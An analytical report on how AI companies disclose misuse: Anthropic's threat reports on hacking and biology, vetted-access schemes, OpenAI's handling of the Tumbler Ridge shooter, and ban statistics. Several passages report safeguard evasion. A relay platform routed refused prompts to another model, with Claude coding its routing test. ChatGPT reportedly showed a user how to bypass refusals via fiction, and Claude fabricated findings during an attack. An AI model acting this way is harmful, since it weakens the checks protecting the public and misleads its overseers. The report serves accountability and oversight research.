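OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. Google reported in February 2026 that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its reasoning. The complaints support one another to some extent, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all compete with the developers they accuse. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. This finding is Anthropic's main argument that the public should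 care about distillation, but its threat report gives no data to support it.

### The dispute over the November 2025 report

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise, so defenders could not check their own systems for the attackers. He and others pointed out that the hackers had relied on common open-source tools, which existing security products should detect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

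Anthropic said in the report that it notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so the defenders who most needed the details may have received them privately. It also said that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic would probably not have volunteered this if it only wanted to advertise its model's power.

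In June 2026, Guru and colleagues largely agreed with the critics about the campaign's use of ordinary tools. Its techniques resembled those of dozens of medium-risk accounts, and only its automation set it apart.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is much better at disclosing indicators. It lists some for most of its hacking cases, such as network addresses, domains and malware names. Outsiders still can't use these to determine how much of an attack the AI carried out, because only Anthropic's logs show whether Claude or a person chose each step.

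A commercial motive is harder to rule out. Anthropic uses its 2026 biology cases to argue for vetted access and data retention, both of which it already practises. It also says it found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one distillation case. This may well be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells access to these models, and outsiders can't check the claim.

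### New abilities or more speed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to disagree about what attackers gain from AI. Nimmo and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that AI made OpenAI's malicious users faster without giving them new offensive abilities. Google wrote in February 2026 that state-backed hackers had not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because AI can supply labour that only well-funded groups used to have.

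Their findings on techniques are similar, though. Anthropic found no operation that relied on a method entirely new to defenders. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic says AI has mainly lowered the cost of an attack, so victims who were previously not worth the effort have become worthwhile targets.

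Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to judge a new ability against what the individual operator could already do or what anyone could. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Spy agencies have long had Arabic speakers, so the ability was new only to that operator.

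The companies were also looking at different periods and different kinds of use. OpenAI's statement is eleven months older than Anthropic's, and models improved a great deal in that time. OpenAI's published cases mostly involve people who used a chatbot to write and translate, while most of the hackers in Anthropic's sample used a coding agent.

None of these reports compared attackers who had AI with similar attackers who didn't. Anthropic writes that the hacking campaigns it described would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is its investigators' judgement, and they often know little about what the hackers could do before they used AI. Two members of a Chinese espionage group were undergraduates, which seems to be only weak evidence that AI can replace experience, because both were studying computing and one had already interned at a security company.

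## Estimating uplift from usage records: the biology cases

Uplift is hard to measure from a provider's logs because the logs don't show what the user would have done without the AI. Suppose a biologist drafts a grant application in an hour with a chatbot's help. The chatbot saved her nearly three weeks if the draft would otherwise have taken her that long, but almost no time if she would otherwise have used another company's chatbot, and the logs would look the same in both cases.

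A controlled trial supplies the missing comparison. Researchers assign people at random to two groups, give both groups the same task, and let only one group use the AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

In a hypothetical trial, 12 of 20 biology students with AI solve a laboratory problem, compared with 7 of 20 without it. The estimated uplift is 25 percentage points (60% − 35%). With groups this small, the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the true uplift could be zero.

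It is also hard to recreate real misuse in a trial. Researchers can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use harmless substitutes or written plans, and few virologists with their own laboratories are likely to volunteer. Usage records cover such virologists working on real projects, but without a comparison group.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic tries to judge uplift by how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It introduces these measures in the part about hacking, where they seem to mean how fast attackers work, how many targets they handle and how far they get with each one. Logs show fairly well how fast someone worked with Claude and how much they produced. To judge uplift from this, Anthropic also has to estimate what the person could have done alone. In its biology cases, it mostly describes the kind of help Claude gave and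 doesn't score that help on the three measures.

### Five research projects

Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. All five cases involve working scientists who got around Anthropic's regional restrictions.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain. The project involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties, on how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further.

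The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. It disguised their location and used a service with zero data retention to hide what they wrote. It also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, the operator regained access within days. The platform's developers then wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude normally refused reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code, since the developers had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

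The platform shows why an uplift estimate has to specify what "without AI" means. If the competitor's model gave equally good answers, Claude's refusals made little difference to the project, even if AI as a whole made a large difference. Anthropic doesn't say which model this was or whether it answered.

Claude also edited some of the chikungunya project's later research documents, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. Anthropic infers from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal, yet it cites the case as evidence that its classifiers reliably guard the areas they cover. This is true of the original request, but the later editing shows that related work could still get past them.

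That month, Anthropic found another researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic doesn't say what led it to the researcher. The work was at an early stage, but the data suggested that the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. Claude helped plan studies, analyse data, interpret results and decide which experiments to prioritise.

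All of these conversations used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. The company says that classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of research, though it doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger model. It judged the uplift to be limited, describing it as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", although designing a study is not usually clerical work. The low estimate seems more reasonable given Anthropic's finding that these models can't do expert-level biology, but that finding comes from its knowledge of the models, not from the logs alone.

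The quickest piece of work in the five cases was for a customer of the reseller that served more than a dozen people through one account. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox and mpox viruses, for a state-linked laboratory. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Anthropic traced the account's logins to proxies that a previously banned group of accounts had also used.

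The classifier let the application through because the project explicitly aimed to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that knowing how these viruses suppress the immune system could also help someone preserve or strengthen that ability. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long this scientist would have needed without Claude, or how good the application was, though an hour is fast for a full application.

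The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other treatments, but the atlas also included molecules that could lead to paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme and used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports, asking it to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague.

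Anthropic's classifier allowed most of the venom and toxin work by design. It is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. The company doesn't say which models the researchers used or estimate how much Claude sped up their work.

The five cases therefore provide little evidence about the people many experts worry about most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts who saw AI's main threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise considers this the most immediate risk of misuse. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training and, in at least some cases, laboratories. Any uplift they got probably came from faster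 or better research, and it can't be used to estimate what a novice would gain.

### A sweep of 30 days

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential, meaning they could be used for good or harm. It doesn't say how many had that potential. If "most" means more than half, at most 17 were not ordinary civilian science.

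The sweep is better evidence of what such institutions use Claude for than five cases chosen because they were worrying. It still can't show whether these institutions do an unusual amount of dual-use research, because many American and European virologists also study dangerous pathogens and Anthropic published no comparable sweep of universities in countries where it offers Claude. The sweep would also have missed scientists who hid their affiliation well.

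### The argument for vetted access

Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't make its most capable models safe for biology, because the same information can help produce a vaccine or a weapon. A classifier can recognise the subject of a request, but an expert who intends harm has no reason to reveal that intent. Users who openly state a harmful purpose are therefore probably not very sophisticated.

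Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a secret Soviet programme that employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so even a classifier that could detect their intentions perfectly would have found no intent to cause harm.

A provider that relies on a classifier therefore has to either block a lot of useful science or let some dangerous work through. Anthropic wants to also use information that isn't in the text of a request. Under vetted access, it would know who the user is and where they work, and investigators could use stored data to see how a project develops over time.

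*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5 instead. An update in August reduced these switches by about 85% in testing, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. The classifier continued to block questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology.

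Anthropic regards Opus 5 as a safer model to switch to because it is less capable in biology. Switching probably limits the help a dangerous user gets, but it can still leave them with a very useful assistant, since Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application in an hour.

The case for vetting is also incomplete, because the Biopreparat scientists might have passed a check of their identity, employer and purpose. They worked at real institutes and could honestly have described their research as defensive. To exclude them, a provider would have needed to know what their institutes were really for. With vetting, providers therefore have to judge which institutions and governments to trust instead of judging a person's intentions. That may be easier, but AI companies have no special expertise in it.

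### Replies from biosecurity researchers

Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone planned to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work.

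Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked biosecurity researchers about the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A military laboratory may study them to protect soldiers, as American ones do. He said that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme.

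Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Much of this never appears in a chat, so his reply supports Anthropic's point that text alone isn't enough. It also makes the five cases look less alarming.

The researchers' efforts to hide are also ambiguous. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may simply want the best tools for their work. Another expert, who asked Gounder not to name them, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe.

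Probability theory supports this caution. The odds that a scientist works on weapons change with a new piece of evidence as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the work is for weapons ÷ chance of the evidence if it is ordinary)

In regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, a cancer researcher has to disguise their location to use it, just as a weapons scientist does. The disguise is about equally likely in either case, so it barely changes the odds that the user is a weapons scientist. The request for vague progress reports is stronger evidence because the regional ban doesn't explain it, though scientists sometimes withhold details to protect unpublished work.

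Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers under its regional rules, which apply whatever a user is working on, so the bans don't settle the question either.

Anthropic chose the cases, judged how much Claude had helped and drew the policy conclusions. Because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, outsiders can't look up the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to check. A government body or independent laboratory could examine the records confidentially, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has done so.

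*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's assessments of new models, arguing that the company's judgement of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence and that the company has disclosed no independent assessment of it.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases. He said it was bad news that these efforts were voluntary, and worse that no American policy requires developers to assess their general or biology-specific models for biological risks at the level of national security. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful models undergo such a review.

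Some biologists think the restrictions already go too far. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an essay that appeared before the threat report, argues that companies should base restrictions on data and careful study, not on imagined catastrophes. It adds that because Chinese models exist, regulation would delay access to the most advanced capabilities by less than a year. The chikungunya platform lends this some support, since its developers turned to other models when Claude refused. A delay could still be valuable if defenders used the time well.

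### How companies vet scientists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards, including Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the 30-day storage rule applies to Mythos models by default, but the company plans to offer an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems.

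Verified scientists don't always get access to the strongest models. Under Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory can verify their position and then add lab members to a shared plan. When Anthropic announced this in August 2026, it still limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models. A laboratory head may also know little about how each member uses the account.

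OpenAI publishes more detailed conditions in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its general models and requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission and the uses OpenAI has approved. The terms also call for channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who oversees access. The customer must report suspected unauthorised access, misuse or a breach of the terms within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

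These conditions make the customer responsible for part of the monitoring. A university can notice things that OpenAI can't, such as a researcher ordering materials that have nothing to do with their project. But the 24-hour rule only helps once someone becomes suspicious, and an institution that supports the harmful work has no reason to report it.

OpenAI has two levels of access to GPT-Rosalind, its specialised biology models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery level is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and the Research level includes the newer GPT-6 model for more advanced work. Moving from Discovery to Research requires an additional review.

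The less advanced level has the stricter monitoring. OpenAI doesn't explain why or describe what the monitoring involves, but may be relying on the extra vetting of Research customers. If so, a Research user who turned to harmful work would have a more capable model and face less scrutiny.

OpenAI also prohibits approved customers from offering the Rosalind models to outsiders through their own products. This rule should make platforms like the one in the chikungunya case easier to shut down, since an approved organisation that ran one would break its contract. Approved customers don't automatically get zero data retention.

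OpenAI launched the models in April 2026 only for qualified businesses in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, a day after Anthropic published its biology cases. Vetting laboratories across many countries is presumably harder, because company registers, research oversight and links to the military vary widely. But OpenAI has a reason to keep expanding access. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for scientists doing beneficial work.

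Google has published less about how it chooses scientific users. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes a safety process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring, and promises "trusted researchers" access to the company's latest systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. It doesn't explain how a researcher becomes trusted, what Google monitors or how many people have access.

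Google gives some users access through their institutions. Google Cloud reports that Google DeepMind is giving all 17 US National Laboratories access to AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that helps researchers develop hypotheses. These laboratories have their own security rules, so Google may need to do less vetting. A small university or a new biotechnology company can't offer the same reassurance.

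### Specialised biological tools

Scientists also use AI models built for specific biological tasks, such as predicting protein structures or designing new proteins. Bettelheim and Owens describe a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments. If users can download a model and run it themselves, the developer can't monitor them and can vet them only before the download.

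General AI agents can make these tools easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that developers miss when they test the two separately. A company that tests only its own agent could therefore underestimate the uplift a user gets from the combination.

The combination also creates an opportunity for monitoring, because when an agent uses a biological tool, the agent's provider can see the instructions it sends and the results it receives, even if the tool's developer sees nothing. OpenAI offers all users of its coding agent, Codex, a plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. OpenAI has no such record when a scientist runs the same tools without the agent.

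Even with the agent, the record may be incomplete. OpenAI advises scientists with large datasets to keep the files in their own storage and have GPT-Rosalind run specific analyses on them. This is faster than putting everything into the conversation, but OpenAI then probably receives only the commands and selected results. A reviewer might see that someone compared two sets of genetic sequences but not which organism they came from.

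Google DeepMind is adapting SynthID, its technique for adding hidden marks to AI-generated content, for use on AI-designed biological sequences. Companies that make DNA to order could then check for the mark and look more closely at risky designs. This might catch a design that a provider's monitoring missed, but only if the tool that produced it added the mark and nobody removed it.

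## When a provider tells the police: the Tumbler Ridge case

Anthropic could ban the scientists in its biology cases without knowing what they intended. If a provider thinks a user may be planning to shoot people, a ban may not be enough. The provider also has to decide whether to tell the police, often with little evidence except the user's own words. In the best-documented case, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user named Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025 but did not refer her to the police. On February 10, 2026, when she was 18, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself.

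### From the flag to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her, because it found no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

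TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that the chats described gun violence and that employees debated whether to contact Canadian police. O'Leary mentions no disagreement among the staff. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the lawsuit is not independent confirmation. Altman has apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police, but his apology does not establish who made the decision.

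After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. The company discovered the account only after the police named her publicly, which suggests that staff found it by searching for her name. If so, comparing new accounts with the names of people banned for violence might have exposed it sooner, but it would also flag strangers who share a name.

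OpenAI has since described her use of ChatGPT in a court filing, most of which became public on December 7, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her to seek professional help over 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's argument that its safeguards often worked, but they also mean the company had many warning signs. If a large share of the refusals involved the second account, OpenAI had another chance to notice her.

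The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had called an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer "super cute". OpenAI accuses the people suing it of quoting the conversations selectively.

Other people had seen signs of trouble too. TechCrunch reports that local police had been called to the family's home after she started a fire while on drugs, that she had apparently made a game on Roblox simulating a mass shooting in a mall, and that she had posted about guns on Reddit. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American authorities charged a 30-year-old from Washington state with conspiracy in connection with the shooting. If the charge is correct, at least one other person probably knew something of her plans.

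### What changed in the test

Under the June 2025 test, the planning had to be both credible and imminent. O'Leary doesn't define either word or quote the full criteria. In their ordinary senses, "credible" means that the user seemed serious and able to act, and "imminent" means that violence seemed close.

According to her letter, the company made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. In April 2026, OpenAI described the new standard as an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company therefore no longer needs to find a plan. A user who writes for weeks about wanting to hurt classmates could now meet the standard without mentioning a date or a weapon.

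O'Leary writes that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. This is a significant admission, because OpenAI decided against a referral on the same evidence. But the judgement is easy to make now that the user has killed eight people. A better check would be to mix the June 2025 file with similar files from users who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which ones they would refer.

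The admission also raises a question about the word "imminent", because the attack came almost eight months after the ban. If the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account to police in June 2025, either the company now uses "imminent" more loosely than most people do, or its reviewers would have made the right referral partly because they wrongly thought violence was imminent.

The timing of the change is also unclear. O'Leary says that OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before her letter, so some of this work probably preceded the shooting. She doesn't say whether anyone reopened old cases when the criteria changed. OpenAI had closed this account, so the new criteria would have helped only if someone had reviewed it again.

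### Arguments for and against warning earlier

The strongest reason to warn police earlier is that a missed call may lead to a massacre, which is far worse than the unpleasant visit that may follow an unnecessary one. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes British Columbia's blunt claim in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The RCMP is Canada's national police force and also polices many small towns.

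A referral can also be useful when the chats alone prove little. OpenAI's reviewers could see violent fantasies but probably not the police file, and the police knew about the fire but not the chats. Someone who had both pieces of information might have been more worried than someone who had only one. A ban without a referral makes this worse in one respect, because the user learns that the company has noticed her but nobody else does, and the company may lose track of her if she leaves or returns under another account.

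Nobody can know whether a call would have stopped this attack. The police might have visited and found no grounds to act, or they might have found weapons or put her in touch with a psychiatrist. British Columbia's claim that a call "could" have prevented the shooting is reasonable, but it would be much harder to show that a call probably would have.

The main argument against a looser rule for referring users to the police is that it would produce more false alarms. In an invented example, OpenAI's staff review 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 10 of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, staff refer 2 of those 10 and 0.1% of the others, or about 100 people. Under a looser rule, they refer 6 of the 10 and 2% of the others, or about 2,000 people. The looser rule finds four more attackers, but it also adds about 1,900 mistaken referrals, or 475 for each extra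 attacker.

Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do. Making 475 mistaken referrals may be acceptable for a chance to prevent a shooting if an officer checks existing records and makes a phone call. But if armed officers turn up at 475 homes, some of them with a teenager in a mental health crisis inside, the referrals could themselves get people hurt. A provider has little control over how the police respond, particularly when the user lives in another country.

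Fear of being reported to the police may also keep people from telling a chatbot about their violent thoughts, and they would then miss its advice to seek help. Crime novelists and people describing abuse might hold back too, though they have innocent reasons to write about violence.

Other users may switch to a different provider, so a strict provider can lose sight of the users it is most worried about. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the court filing, describes how Van Rootselaar responded to a series of cautious answers in the fall of 2025 by writing that she disliked the new version of ChatGPT and would use other AI tools. According to OpenAI, her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

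Privacy is a weaker objection to telling the police than it first appears, at least in the most serious cases. OpenAI's reviewers had already read Van Rootselaar's chats and only had to decide whether to pass them on. Privacy matters more for the people who would be reported under a looser rule, because a police record can affect someone for years and they may never learn that a chatbot company caused it.

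These objections seem to apply mainly to automatic reporting and very low thresholds. They are less persuasive against referring someone to the police when trained reviewers have already banned that person over violent content and still find them worrying after a closer look. OpenAI also has options short of contacting the police. It can alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if it detects signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. Neither would have helped unless someone had set it up beforehand.

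### Whether the law requires a warning

The victims and their families are suing OpenAI in an American federal court. By September 2026 they had brought 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. In its own lawsuit, British Columbia seeks money for the town's recovery and an order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

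OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the claims. It argues that any trial belongs in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, and that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". It has made a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That would be harder to argue about Tumbler Ridge, since OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account and considered a referral.

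The therapist's duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. The therapist in that case had alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go.

OpenAI's distinction has some merit, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers have only text from one of hundreds of millions of users. But its own criteria now go further than the duty it rejects, since it is willing to refer someone who has named no target. The company apparently believes that it should make such referrals by choice, and that nobody should be able to sue it when it gets one wrong.

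A legal duty could also have unwelcome effects. If a court held that OpenAI owed a warning because its staff had read the chats, providers might read fewer chats. Or they might refer every doubtful case to protect themselves, which would overwhelm the police with false alarms. Limiting the duty to cases that reviewers had already judged serious would reduce the false alarms, but providers would still have a reason to read fewer chats.

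The court had not ruled on these arguments by early December 2026, but it had ruled on secrecy. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed, except for passages such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT.

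The ruling gives outsiders a chance to compare a provider's decision with the conversations behind it. In most published misuse cases, they have only the provider's summary. However, they will see only what the parties put before the court, which may differ from what the reviewers saw in June 2025.

### Canada's response

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill, in June 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and adopt protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

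British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short, and in September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

A law that forced companies to report users would raise constitutional questions. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. The protection against searches limits what the state can do, so it could matter more if the state ordered companies to look for dangerous users and report them than if companies reported users on their own initiative.

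Canadian privacy regulators have not yet published findings on the referral decision. Their joint findings against OpenAI in May 2026 concerned ChatGPT's early models. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that that investigation began in 2023. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating matters related to the shooting. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a court to review the commissioner's order for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

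### How many referrals OpenAI makes

O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" in her February letter. OpenAI did not give the number of referrals in its April statement. It said only that a "limited subset" of cases reaches the in-depth investigation that can lead to a referral.

OpenAI does count the requests it receives from governments for data about users. Under the policy that OpenAI (2026) applies to these requests, the company hands over data only in response to a valid legal demand or if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Its table of requests for the second half of 2025 has no line for the referrals it makes on its own initiative, so a rise in government requests would not show that OpenAI is reporting more people.

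Tumbler Ridge shows that OpenAI's June 2025 test could let through someone who went on to kill. But we can learn almost nothing from one shooting about how often the threshold fails without knowing how many cases reviewers referred and how many they decided not to refer. One such failure would be 0.5% of rejected referrals if OpenAI's reviewers rejected 200 that year, and 0.005% if they rejected 20,000. There may be other failures that nobody has connected to a chat, since investigators usually look for a person's ChatGPT history only after something terrible has happened.

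The opposite mistake, referring someone harmless, is even less visible because there is no attack for the news to cover. OpenAI would need the police to tell it what they found to learn how often this happens. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, but she described them as a way for OpenAI to send information quickly and didn't mention receiving any.

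## Ban totals and legally required reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how many reports of child sexual abuse they make and how many requests for users' data they get from governments. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. OpenAI doesn't say how many users it refers to the police. Laws in the United States, Europe and China require further reports, but not for most kinds of misuse.

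### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The company publishes these totals twice a year on its Transparency Hub web page, along with the numbers of appeals and overturned bans. The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

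| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

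The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% in late 2025 to about 11% in early 2026. The 11% covers only the bans that were appealed, about 1 in 29, so it isn't the error rate for all bans. The 42,000 overturned bans were 0.37% of all 11.4 million, which would be the error rate only if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban.

If bans that users didn't appeal were mistaken as often as bans they did appeal, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake, not 42,000. The true number is probably below 1.2 million, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers, who can open another account. But some innocent users don't appeal either, especially those with free accounts they had hardly used.

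The 11% is uncertain even as a success rate for appeals. Anthropic published the figure on July 23, three weeks after the period ended, and by October it was warning of slow replies. Some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been undecided at publication. If Anthropic had decided only half of them, the success rate among those would be 21%. The company also judges its own bans, so the statistics don't distinguish wrongly rejected appeals from correctly rejected ones.

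Anthropic's Transparency Hub contains no estimate of the error rate for all bans. Anthropic could produce one by having reviewers re-examine a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If they checked 1,000 bans and found 20 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take one percentage point.

Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that something changed, but Anthropic doesn't explain what. It may have begun banning accounts on weaker evidence, or for reasons that a user can easily disprove, such as a suspected location. It may also have become more lenient on appeal.

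### Why the totals don't measure misuse

The stated grounds for a ban have widened. Anthropic (2025) attributed its bans in late 2024 and early 2025 to violations of its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses. For late 2025, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total for late 2025 can therefore include people whose only violation was using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

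Earlier totals may have included some of these people too, in which case Anthropic only corrected its description. Either way, the jump in 2026 can't be due to the new wording, which already applied to the 1.45 million bans of the previous six months.

The totals also count accounts rather than people. The first three distillation campaigns that Anthropic exposed involved about 24,000 accounts. If a single program opened 1,000 accounts a day and Anthropic caught every one, it would add 181,000 bans to a half-year total, even if none of the accounts ever sent a message. Conversely, one banned account may have served a dozen of a reseller's customers.

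Anthropic does not give the number of users alongside its ban totals, so readers cannot calculate the share of accounts it banned. If Claude had eight times as many accounts in early 2026 as in late 2025, that share would hardly have changed. Better detection would also raise the total without any increase in misuse.

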